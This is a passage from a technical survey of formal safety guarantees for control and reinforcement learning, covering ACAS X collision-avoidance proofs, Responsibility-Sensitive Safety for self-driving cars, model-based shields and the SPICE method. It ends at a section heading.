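The assumption that the intruder flies straight is easier to relax. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) calls the earlier limits on intruders "severe restrictions". The paper replaces the hybrid program with a hybrid game, in which the two pilots make separate choices. It proves that the pilot who receives the advisory has a strategy that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits.

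The limits cannot disappear altogether. If the intruder could out-manoeuvre the other aircraft, no strategy would work. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore assume that its vertical acceleration never exceeds a constant *c*. They consider this reasonable because the type of aircraft determines how sharply it can manoeuvre. The pilot cannot measure the intruder's acceleration and has to prepare for the worst, so the winning strategy accelerates at

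$$a_{\text{lo}} + c,$$

where a_lo is the acceleration needed relative to the intruder. If both terms are a quarter of *g*, the pilot must pull half of *g*, twice the standard response. If the pilot pulls only the standard quarter, the proof can still allow an intruder that accelerates at an eighth of *g*, but only an eighth then remains for getting out of its way. Either way, the new model assumes less about the intruder and asks more of the pilot, whose behaviour was already the weaker assumption.

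More general models also take more work to prove safe. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. For the later models, Cleaveland and colleagues report the number of steps in each proof script and the time a computer took to check it.

| What the model allows | Proof steps | Checking time |
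|---|---|---|
| Intruder flies straight, one advisory for ever | 163 | 18 s |
| Intruder changes vertical speed, one advisory for ever | 196 | 35 s |
| Intruder flies straight, a later advisory may correct the first | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Intruder changes vertical speed, a later advisory may correct the first | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

Letting the intruder move freely added little to the length of the simplest proof. Allowing a correction, as the real system does, made the proof about 20 times longer. The last proof is shorter than the one before it because experience with the earlier proof helped. Cleaveland and colleagues warn that proof length is only a rough measure of effort. They left the combination of a turning intruder and later corrections for future work.

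Some of this work can be automated or reused. The active-corners method automatically generates an explicit safe region from the aircraft's path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the original ACAS X model to show how a proof about one description of a safe region can carry over to an equivalent description. Both still require an assumption about the pilot's reaction time.

### Other drivers

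Aircraft usually have empty sky around them, but a car on a busy motorway may have vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. No hand-written model can then both describe everything the drivers might do and support a proof of safety. Keeping speed is unsafe if the car in front may brake, braking is unsafe if the driver behind may fail to brake, and the cars alongside leave no room to swerve. This state therefore cannot belong to any inductive invariant φ, and an agent that must avoid such states can hardly use the road.

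In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, conclude that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in an accident. They propose a different guarantee, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which the car never causes an accident and can compensate for "reasonable" mistakes by other drivers. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. They also want to show that there would be no accidents if everyone followed it.

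This changes what the worst-case model means. Let R(s, a) contain every next state that could occur while all the other drivers behave reasonably. It is smaller than the true set of possible next states, so a proof based on R is not a proof that the car will never crash. But if the car stays inside an invariant under R and still ends up in a crash, then

$$\text{crash} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{at some step the next state lay outside } R(s,a).$$

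If the car's own equipment worked as modelled, a driver who behaved unreasonably must have caused the crash. The proof shows that the car was not to blame, which may be very useful to a court or an insurer, but it does not protect the passengers from a reckless driver.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable, because it can't be determined from physics alone. RSS has parameters whose values Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave to discussions with regulators. In the earlier cruise-control example, assuming that the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 nearly halved the safe gap. By choosing between such limits, regulators would also decide who is to blame for a crash if the lead car brakes at 7 m/s².

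*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. So a car moved to another country might need a new model even if its brakes and tyres stay the same.

Within these assumptions, the mathematics is manageable. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS as a hybrid program in KeYmaera X and proves that cars driving along the same lane don't collide. The proof covers only motion along the lane. The paper also translates the model into Python code while preserving the safety proof, and uses monitors to measure how well a simulation agrees with the model. If testing an unverified model reveals a crash, the counterexample also applies to the formal model.

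### Whether test driving could replace the model

A model of other drivers is hard to justify, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a manufacturer cannot feasibly show that a car is safe by driving it for many miles and counting the accidents instead. They estimate that human drivers cause about one fatal accident per million hours and suggest that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours.

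Suppose that a car has a fatal accident with probability *p* in each hour, independently. The chance that it completes *n* hours without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

After 1/p hours this chance is still about 37%, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the rate is below *p*. If *p* is one in a billion, even that weak evidence would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Bringing the chance down to 5% would take about three times as many miles. A change to a single line of the planning software could introduce a new fault, so the count would have to start again.

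Simulated miles can also give the wrong accident rate for a new driving policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one policy, and a second policy that occasionally does something strange that confuses human drivers. If the first policy never did this, the simulator may be wrong about the second without any sign of error, as with the untried move in environments A and B.

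The argument is sound for very rare accidents, and it explains why people take the trouble to write models. It is much weaker for less serious accidents. A warehouse robot that is allowed to bump into a shelf once in a thousand hours needs about 3,000 hours of driving without a collision for the same confidence, and a small fleet could collect that in weeks. The RSS limits themselves also still need evidence, because a proof that assumes drivers behave reasonably gives no accident rate until someone measures how often drivers behave unreasonably.

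### Why some limits are harder to write than others

The assumption about the lead driver in cruise control is much safer than the assumption about the pilot in ACAS X. The cruise-control proof needs an upper limit on how hard the lead car can brake, and the tyres, brakes and road surface set one whatever the driver intends. The ACAS X proof needs a lower limit on how quickly the pilot responds, but the mechanics of the aircraft don't guarantee that the pilot will respond.

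The same goes for the car surrounded by traffic, whose safety depends on the driver behind braking in time. A model that includes only physically certain limits on people is often sound but too weak to prove safety, because it has to allow for a person who does nothing. Assuming a minimum response makes a proof possible, but that assumption needs support from training, law or data, each of which has exceptions.

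This suggests that people can write worst-case models by hand when the proof needs upper limits on what others can do and lower limits on what the agent's own well-maintained equipment can do. When the proof relies on other people to help, a hand-written limit is more like a forecast.

Perception creates a similar problem, since a proof needs a guaranteed minimum accuracy. VSRL's guarantee relied on a detector whose errors nobody could bound, and the ACAS X comparison assumed perfect measurements. RSS handles perception statistically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use at least two independent sensing systems for each object, so that engineers can test each system separately on recorded data. They say about 100,000 hours of data would then be enough to support their target of one fatality per billion hours.

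If two systems each fail in one hour out of 31,600, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if heavy snow blinds both at once, they can fail together thousands of times more often than that, even though each system's own failure rate looks excellent. Someone therefore has to write down and defend the assumption of independence too.

Models also go out of date. Jeannin and colleagues kept quantities such as the pilot's acceleration as symbols, so that their proofs would still hold if a later version of ACAS X changed the numbers. This worked for every advisory except one, recently added for encounters with several intruders, which the model could not express. Covering a new kind of behaviour requires a new model and a new proof, even where a change in the numbers may need only a new calculation.

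Finally, in some environments nobody knows which limits to write, which was the 2020 reviewers' concern about completely unknown domains. The Revel paper, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, acknowledges that correct safety specifications are hard to write and suggests, as future work, updating the worst-case model during learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court et al.), published six years after those reviews, goes further, stating that the requirement to know the dynamics relevant to safety is "seldom met in practice".

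This judgement applies most directly to probabilistic shields, which need the probability of each outcome. An engineer who cannot say how often a car brakes at 7 m/s² may still be certain that it never brakes at 20 m/s², which is enough for a worst-case model. *Robust Shielding* does not survey how often people have the necessary knowledge, and its method assumes known safety labels and some prior data from earlier runs or a simulator. "Seldom" is therefore fair for exact probabilities, but too strong for the limits of ordinary machines.

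### Making the assumptions hold

The simplest reply to these difficulties from supporters of hand-written models is to loosen the limits until nobody doubts them, but this can make the model less useful. When Jeannin and colleagues assumed an immediate response in their ACAS X analysis, 10.4 billion states had no advisory that passed their first test. With a 5-second delay and free acceleration of up to half of *g*, this rose to 13.5 billion. In those extra three billion states, the looser model can no longer help the system choose between good and bad advice, even though a typical pilot might be safe there.

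Another reply is to check the assumptions during operation, as ModelPlex does. ACAS X already does something similar. Its tables take into account whether the pilot was complying at the previous step, so a pilot who fails to respond may receive different advice. The new advice can resolve an encounter that a single advisory would not have, but only if there is still time to act on it.

Engineers can also change the system to fit the model better. Airbus describes a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, and another that uses the autopilot or flight director to help the crew follow them. If an autopilot carries out the manoeuvre, the proof can rely on a minimum response from a machine instead of a person, and engineers can test that minimum repeatedly before the aircraft flies. This seems better than lengthening the delay in the model, which makes the proof more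 cautious but doesn't make any pilot respond.

The remaining option is to restrict where the system operates. The single-intruder model is useless when many aircraft are close together, but the European data contained no such encounter in over nine million flight hours, so excluding these encounters would barely restrict operation there. For a self-driving car, the equivalent might be a fenced mine or a lane reserved for automated vehicles, where an operator controls every vehicle and can enforce the minimum response assumed of the vehicle behind. On public roads, the owner of one car has no such control, and restricting the car to quiet roads or good weather only makes dangerous behaviour by others less likely.

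## Learning from data within a hand-written model

Some limits, such as the grip of a road or the force of a draught on a drone, are hard to write by hand only because engineers don't know them precisely. A very cautious value keeps the model sound but can make the shield too strict to be useful. As a compromise, people can write a cautious model, or a family of possible models, and the agent can narrow it down with data.

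### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a list of candidate models, each a hybrid program with its own safety proof. As in Justified Speculative Control, each candidate has a controller monitor for proposed actions and a model monitor for their results. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It strikes out any candidate whose model monitor rejects the latest change of state.
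2. It lists the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining candidates permit.
3. It picks one of these actions, using an ordinary learning algorithm.

If M_t is the list of candidates at step *t*, the agent may choose in state *s* from

$$A_t(s) = \bigcap_{m \in M_t} \{\, a : m \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s \,\}.$$

Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if the original list contains at least one accurate model. A model counts as accurate if it has a complete safety proof and allows every transition the real environment can make, which makes it a sound worst-case model.

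Real transitions never contradict the accurate candidate, so it stays on the list as long as its monitor raises no false alarms. While it is there, every action the agent takes passes its controller monitor, so its proof applies even if the agent doesn't know which candidate is accurate.

The theorem also assumes that some action is always safe in all the remaining candidates. This assumption can fail even when each candidate is reasonable by itself. For example, one candidate might require braking because the car in front could stop, while another requires a steady speed because the driver behind could fail to brake.

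If the list contains no accurate model, the data may eliminate every candidate. The algorithm as written then permits every action, because no monitor is left to block one. Justified Speculative Control responds to a failed model in the same way and has the same drawback.

The agent faces fewer restrictions when fewer candidate models remain, so it can gain from experiments that rule some out. A second version of the algorithm favours such experiments, as long as the actions are safe under every remaining candidate. If every state has a safe action that would reveal a particular model to be wrong, the probability that the algorithm has ruled out that model tends to 1.

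### Limits that no observation can refute

Whether such an action exists depends on what kind of models are on the list. In the cruise-control example, suppose the engineers cannot agree whether the lead car can brake at up to 6, 8 or 10 m/s², so they list all three models. At 30 m/s, these models require gaps of 20.3, 39.1 and 50.3 metres respectively, and the agent has to satisfy every model that remains on the list.

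| Hardest braking seen so far | Models remaining | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 6, 8 and 10 | 50.3 m |
| 7 m/s² | 8 and 10 | 50.3 m |
| 9 m/s² | 10 | 50.3 m |

Seeing the lead car brake mildly does not rule out any of the models, because a car that can brake at 10 m/s² can also brake at 3 m/s². Harder braking rules out only models whose braking limit is too low, and these had no effect on the following distance while the 10 m/s² model was on the list. The agent therefore learns something about the lead car but can never use it to drive closer.

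The same thing happens whenever the candidates are nested bounds, meaning that each model allows everything the tighter ones allow:

$$P\#_8(s,a) \subseteq P\#_{10}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If the 8 m/s² model is sound, every real transition fits it and therefore fits the 10 m/s² model too. No experiment can distinguish them, so the condition for eliminating a wrong model is not met. Dropping the 10 m/s² model would require a statistical judgement that braking harder than 8 m/s² cannot happen because it has not been observed.

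When models make exact predictions, a single test can rule out a wrong one. Suppose the follower's tyres have a friction coefficient of either 0.41 or 0.61, so that full braking slows the car at about 4 or 6 m/s². Half a second of full braking then reduces its speed by about 2 m/s in one model and 3 m/s in the other, so one test shows which model is wrong. The test is safe in both models if nobody is close behind. If it rules out the model with less grip, the required gap falls from 79.1 metres to 39.1. With sensor noise, each model has to predict a range instead of a single value, but the test still works if the ranges don't overlap.

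Exact models have their own weakness because the real value may change. Suppose the car brakes on dry tarmac, rules out the model for wet tarmac, and then reaches a wet patch. Neither candidate model was accurate for the whole journey, so the theorem did not cover this case.

### What the 2019 experiments tested

Fulton and Platzer used exact values. In their cruise-control test, the follower's relative acceleration is the commanded value multiplied by an unknown number *p*. If the controller commands 2 m/s² for half a second, the relative speed changes by 0.8 m/s when *p* is 0.8 and by 1.2 m/s when *p* is 1.2. The agent can therefore determine *p* from the effect of any nonzero command, and it selects the right value while it drives. The simulator drew a random value of *p* for each episode and kept it constant throughout.

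The agent trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps and never crashed, whereas Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times and earned much less reward. The improvement is large, but the earlier method had a single model with the wrong value of *p*, while the new one had a family of models that included the correct one. The experiment confirms the theorem where its condition holds, but it did not test other forms of model error, such as a delay.

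In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection where there was another car and then avoid a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The pedestrian might walk along the pavement indefinitely or eventually step into the crosswalk. The agent restored the full list of candidates when it moved from the first task to the second. This is a sensible way to handle changing conditions if the agent can detect when they change. However, the paper reports no crash counts or rewards for this test.

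### Changing a model together with its proof

Writing and proving every candidate model separately would take a lot of work. Fulton and Platzer reduce this work with model updates, programs that take a model and its proof and produce a new model with a new proof. One update fills in a measured value for an unknown constant. Another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and widens the controller's safety margin to match. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle and makes the agent keep clear of the whole circle. The theorem prover checks each new proof, so a mistake in an update cannot produce a false proof.

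People still have to foresee how the original model might be wrong. For example, a model family that includes only stationary and circling obstacles doesn't cover a pedestrian who runs in a zigzag.

One of the updates needs no starting model. It searches for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, then generates a controller and a proof that the controller is safe under those equations. But the proof does not show that the equations are right. In the earlier example of environments A and B, which differ only in a move the agent has never tried, this update would receive the same data for both and so produce the same proof.

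### A learned error band

A family of formulas is little help when the error has no simple form. The forces on a small drone vary with its height and speed in ways that are difficult to write down in advance. Fisac and Akametalu, whose framework builds on a 2014 paper by Akametalu and colleagues, therefore split the drone's motion into a hand-written part and an unknown disturbance. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving straight up and down, the vertical speed *v* obeys

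$$\dot v = k_T u + k_0 - 9.8 + d(x),$$

where *u* is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and *x* is the drone's state, its height and speed. The researchers found the constants k_T and k_0 by running the motors with the drone on a scale. The disturbance d(x) covers everything that the other terms leave out.

During flight, a program subtracts the hand-written part from the measured acceleration, which leaves a noisy measurement of *d* at the drone's current state. To estimate *d* elsewhere, it uses a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two points are related. With one variable, the kernel in these experiments is

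$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Points much closer together than the length scale ℓ have similar values, and points several length scales apart are almost unrelated. Given some measurements, standard formulas yield a mean estimate $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point. The error band is then

$$\hat D(x) = [\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,],$$

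with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% band.

Suppose that, before any flight, the mean is zero everywhere and the standard deviation is 1 m/s². The length scale is half a metre of height, and the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The drone then measures 0.8 m/s² once, at a height of 1 metre. The band at that height becomes 0.60 to 0.99 m/s². At 1.5 metres it is still −1.08 to 2.04 m/s², and at 3 metres it is −1.96 to 1.96 m/s², the same as before the measurement.

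The band is narrow near the data and wide far from it, which is sensibly cautious. But the kernel determines how far from the data the band stays narrow, and the kernel is an assumption about untried states that must be justified separately. If the disturbance jumps sharply at 1.1 metres, the band there will be narrow and will miss the true value.

### Planning for the worst disturbance in the band

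The hand-written equation and the band together form a worst-case model, which allows any disturbance in the band at every moment. Fisac and Akametalu then compute the safe states by treating flight as a game. The controller tries to keep the drone off the floor and ceiling, while an adversary picks the worst disturbance in the band. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest surface, negative if the drone is past it. The value of the game is

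$$V(x) = \text{the lowest } l \text{ during the flight, if both sides play as well as possible}.$$

If V(x) is zero or more, a controller starting at *x* can stay safe against any disturbance in the band. These states form an inductive invariant under the controller's best strategy. The learner flies the drone while V is positive, and that strategy takes over when V reaches zero.

A narrower disturbance band gives the learner more freedom to act. Suppose that, in the hand-written part of the model, full thrust slows a falling drone at 5 m/s². If the disturbance can be anywhere within ±1.5 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration is only 3.5 m/s², and a drone falling at 2 m/s needs 57 centimetres to stop in the worst case. With a band of ±0.5 m/s², it needs 44 centimetres.

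The band has a 95% probability of being right at any single state, which is weaker than a 95% probability of being right at every state. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the band would be right at all of them only 36% of the time. Errors at nearby states are related, so the true probability is higher, but finding it takes a lot of computation.

Fisac and Akametalu show that the band only has to be right at all states with one particular value of V, between zero and the drone's current value, because the drone would have to pass through those states to reach danger. The probability that the band is right at all of them was still too slow to calculate in flight, so the drone used a faster test. It kept updating the probability that the band was right at its current state, and switched to the safe strategy when that probability fell too low. This test guarantees only that the drone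 is likely to be moving towards greater safety at that moment, not that it will stay safe for the rest of the flight.

### The quadrotor flights

In the first flight, a drone started in mid-air with an untrained controller, with all settings at zero, so it fell. The safe strategy applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner could climb by itself, and after a minute it roughly followed its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres. The drone never crashed. This flight used a fixed, hand-written band of ±1.5 m/s², so its success is evidence for hand-written bounds, not learned ones.

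The second flight began with the same band but updated it. After 10 seconds of data, the program fitted a Gaussian process and computed a new safe set in about two seconds. The new set was too permissive. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new band, and the band repeatedly failed its test, which stopped the drone from descending. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a safe set between the first two in size. The drone then followed its target again, and the band kept passing the test.

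This shows how a Gaussian process avoids the difficulty with nested bounds. Nothing in the first 10 seconds had contradicted the ±1.5 band, but the program replaced it anyway because it treated small measured disturbances as evidence that large ones were unlikely. This gave the drone more room to fly, but it also meant that the drone briefly relied on a wrong worst-case model.

In the third flight, a lighter drone followed a slow up-and-down path with a hand-set band of ±2 m/s². After 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, whose effect grew as the drone descended. The drone hit the floor repeatedly without the test of the band, but when the test was used, it detected the mismatch and stayed away from the draught.

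A test during operation can therefore prevent accidents that the original model would have allowed, at least when the danger grows gradually. A fan that immediately pushed the drone down at full force would have left less time to react. The evidence is also limited to a few flights in one room and a model with two variables. Fisac and Akametalu acknowledge that both the game calculation and Gaussian processes scale poorly to larger systems.

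### Leaving the invariant set and coming back

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, ask for less hand-written physics. Their Gaussian processes learn how the whole state changes after each action, with no equation of motion to start from. A person supplies these instead:

- a backup controller, which is a simple linear formula;
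- an invariant set, which the backup controller never leaves once inside;
- the limits of the random disturbances and the size of the sensor noise.

They also assume a form of smoothness called a Lipschitz condition, which means that moving the state or action by some distance changes the result by at most a constant *L* times that distance.

Invariant sets for linear controllers are often small, and a shield like Revel's would keep the agent inside. The recovery-based shield lets the agent leave if the backup controller can bring it back within *N* steps. To decide on an action, it predicts the result of that action and then of *N* − 1 further steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ_t and covariance Σ_t, and the shield draws an ellipsoid around it:

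$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{\, x : (x-\mu_t)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_t^{-1}(x-\mu_t) \le z^2 \,\}.$$

The agent may take its action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The calculation replaces sampling, which would need about 46,000 simulated futures per decision to reach a tolerance of one failure in 10,000. In a timing test with *N* = 100, computing the ellipsoids took 6.5 seconds, while only 5,000 samples took 116 seconds.

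Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if each step has a failure probability of at most ε_t, the agent stays safe for a run of *T* steps with probability at least

$$1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \varepsilon_t.$$

With a tolerance of one in 10,000, this is about 0.98 for 200 steps and 0.90 for 1,000. The result depends on the Gaussian processes being well calibrated, meaning that their errors stay within the stated uncertainty. It also assumes that every prediction is normally distributed, which the paper's own statistical tests reject for most of the later prediction steps on the obstacle-avoidance tasks.

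The ellipsoids are also smaller than the tolerance implies, because the paper takes *z* from the normal distribution of a single variable. With four variables, an ellipsoid of that size contains about 99.2% of the probability, not 99.99%. The probability of crossing any one flat boundary is still at most one in 10,000, so the practical effect is small when the safe region has only a few sides.

### Results of the recovery-based shield

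Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with CPO, which limits expected cost, and with DMPS, a shield that is given the exact equations of motion. They tested DMPS without disturbances or sensor noise because it cannot handle them. At the end of training, both shields had a measured safety probability of 1 on all ten tasks, averaged over five runs. CPO's was below 1 on eight of them. The table shows five of the tasks.

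| Task | Reward, recovery-based shield | Reward, DMPS | Reward, CPO | Safety probability, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 0.980 |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 0.995 |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 0.939 |
| Road | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 | 0.974 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.976 |

By the end of training, the agent earned almost as much reward with the learned model as with exact equations, except on the cart and pole. Early in training, however, the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated and the shielded agent entered unsafe states, so the method did not achieve safe exploration in these tests. An engineer could avoid this by collecting the first data under the backup controller alone, though such data would contain little information about the states outside the invariant set.

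Results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, show how much depends on the backup controller. The invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earned its 1,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli also checked this invariant set with 256 simulated runs for each size they tried, which is a statistical test, not a proof.

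The backup controllers also required some knowledge of the dynamics, even though these are described as "unknown." For every task, the researchers derived the controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics around a resting point. This still requires less knowledge than writing a full model by hand, because the approximation only has to be good near that point. An engineer may know how to hold a robot upright without knowing how it moves when it runs. The method cannot be used on a machine that nobody can yet hold steady, because it needs a backup controller to start from.

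### What people still have to write

| Method | What a person writes | What data supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer | The safety property; a family of models that contains an accurate one; a controller and proof for the first model, and the updates that produce the others | Which candidates are wrong, or the value of an unknown constant |
| Fisac and Akametalu | The safe region; equations for the known part of the motion; a first bound on the disturbance; the type of kernel and the confidence level | The size of the disturbance in each state, and warnings when the band no longer fits |
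| Goodall and Belardinelli | The safe region; a backup controller and its invariant set; limits on disturbances and sensor noise; the type of kernel | How the state changes after each action, including outside the invariant set |

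## Learning the whole model through exploration

Some researchers think nobody should have to write any part of the dynamics by hand. On this view, a person marks only the unsafe states, and the agent learns how the environment behaves by exploring it.

The 2020 Revel paper left this problem open. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), by three of Revel's four authors, addresses it with SPICE, which learns its model of the environment from scratch and builds a shield from that model.

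### SPICE's learning loop

SPICE repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment for ten episodes, with the shield checking each action, and records every transition.
2. A program fits a model to all the transitions so far. The model is a piecewise linear function that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. A standard learning algorithm improves the neural policy, using 70 simulated episodes inside the model.
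4. The shield switches to the new model, and the loop starts again.

The model only has to predict one step ahead, and the shield calculates the longer-term consequences. Anderson and colleagues see this as the main advantage over training a neural network to predict danger directly. Such a network needs examples of accidents, whereas a one-step model can learn how a car responds to the accelerator without the car ever breaking the speed limit.

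### Working backwards from the safe states

At each step, the shield first replaces the learned model with a linear formula that is accurate near the current state *s* and the proposed action *a*:

$$s' = As + Ba + c + \Delta, \qquad \text{with every entry of } \Delta \text{ between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon.$$

The unknown error Δ turns a single prediction into a set of possible next states, so the formula serves as P# in a small neighbourhood.

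The shield then computes a weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set out the idea in 1976. If a program adds 1 to *x* and the output must be positive, the weakest precondition is *x* > −1. The condition *x* > 5 would also guarantee a positive output but would exclude harmless inputs.

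In SPICE, the "program" is the linear formula applied *H* times, and the requirement on its output is that the next *H* states are all safe. The calculation works backwards from that requirement, replacing each future state with the formula that produces it and each error with its worst value. This gives a set of linear inequalities on the next *H* actions.

Finally, the shield looks for a sequence of *H* actions that satisfies the inequalities and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The agent takes that first action, and the shield repeats the whole calculation at the next state.

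An obstacle complicates this, because the safe area around it is not convex. For a rectangular obstacle, SPICE can divide the safe area into four overlapping regions: left, right, above and below. Checking every sequence of regions over five steps would mean 4⁵ = 1,024 cases. SPICE checks only plans that stay in one region, which leaves four cases. This rules out some safe plans, but the agent can still get round a corner by entering the overlap between two regions under one plan and leaving it under the next.

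### A speed limit two steps ahead

The paper's example is a car with a speed limit of 1. Each step changes its speed according to

$$v' = v + 0.1a + e, \qquad -0.01 \le e \le 0.01,$$

where *a* is the acceleration and *e* is noise. The car is moving at 0.9, the shield looks two steps ahead, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 1. With the noise at its worst in both steps, the two speeds stay within the limit if

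$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1.$$

These simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8, so the shield rejects the proposal. Anderson and colleagues give 0.8 as the closest safe action, which is right if the car cannot brake. If it can brake, the shield can allow 0.9, since the car can follow it with an acceleration of −0.1.

The difference matters on the next step. Suppose the car cannot brake, accelerates at 0.8 and meets the worst noise, so its speed rises to 0.99. The second inequality then becomes 1.01 + 0.1(a₀ + a₁) ≤ 1, which no car without brakes can satisfy. The plan was safe for two steps, but its first step led to a state with no safe two-step plan. A car with brakes avoids this because an acceleration of −0.1 cancels the worst noise, so the speeds up to 1 form an inductive invariant. SPICE does not search for such an invariant. When it finds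 no safe plan, it falls back on a simple controller that cannot always prevent a violation.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let δ be an upper limit on the probability, in any state and for any action, that the real next state differs from the model's prediction by more than ε. Anderson and colleagues also assume that the linear formula encloses the learned model wherever the agent could get within *H* steps, and that the shield always finds a safe plan. Their Theorem 1 then states that, for any *i* below *H*,

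$$\Pr(\text{the state after } i \text{ steps is safe}) \ge (1-\delta)^i.$$

The inequalities guarantee safety while the predictions stay within ε. At each step, the predictions stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability of staying safe for *i* steps is at least (1 − δ)^*i*.

The experiments used H = 5, so the theorem covers only four steps. With δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.996. The same argument extends to longer runs if the shield finds a safe plan at every step, and the table shows the bound under that extra assumption. The last column corresponds to 1,000 training episodes of 200 steps.

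| δ | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.82 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees very little about safety over 1,000 steps. This guarantee is only a lower bound, and actual safety may be much better, because a wrong prediction on an empty road, for example, does no harm.

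The paper also gives a formula for the model accuracy needed to reach a given level of safety, but the formula does not follow from the theorem. For 99% safety with H = 5, the formula would allow the model to be wrong 98% of the time, while the theorem allows errors in no more than about one step in 400.

### SPICE on Revel's benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on Revel's ten benchmarks with nine random seeds each. They compared it with CPO, which limits expected cost, and with CSC-MBPO, a version of SPICE with a different shield. In CSC-MBPO, a neural network predicts the long-term danger of each action, and the policy draws new actions until the network rates one as safe. The table gives the number of safety violations during training.

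| Benchmark | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| cruise control | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |

SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on eight benchmarks and tied with it at zero on the other two. It earned nearly as much reward as CPO on most of the ten. The paper reports that SPICE reduced violations by an average of 89% compared with CPO and 73% compared with CSC-MBPO. These averages are geometric means of ratios, and they are dominated by large improvements on mountain-car and obstacle. On the other six benchmarks with any violations, SPICE and CSC-MBPO are within 10% of each other by the same measure.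 So the evidence that a computed shield is safer than a learned critic comes mainly from two tasks.

Given its hand-written models, Revel's proof rules out safety violations on all ten benchmarks, while SPICE had more than 1,000 violations on three of them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods differ in kind, calling SPICE "strictly speaking, a statistical approach".

They suggest two reasons why CSC-MBPO did better on cruise control, car-racing and obstacle2. The linear formula can be a poor approximation, and a five-step horizon may be too short to predict an accident. But a very long horizon increased violations on several benchmarks, including cruise control, because errors accumulate at each step until no plan satisfies the inequalities and the fallback controller has to act.

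### The first policy has no protection

In the first round, SPICE has no data from which to learn a model, so the shield cannot check actions and the agent acts at random. The paper's definition of safe exploration exempts this first policy because the agent is assumed to know nothing about the environment beforehand.

This exemption is large for a real machine, since ten episodes of random steering could wreck a car before the shield first switches on. Even in the second round, the shield relies on a model learned from random actions, which may contain little information about the states a better policy will visit.

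Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a conservative model and refining it as data arrive. This would protect the first policy, but a person would have to supply that model, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

### VELM's symbolic formulas

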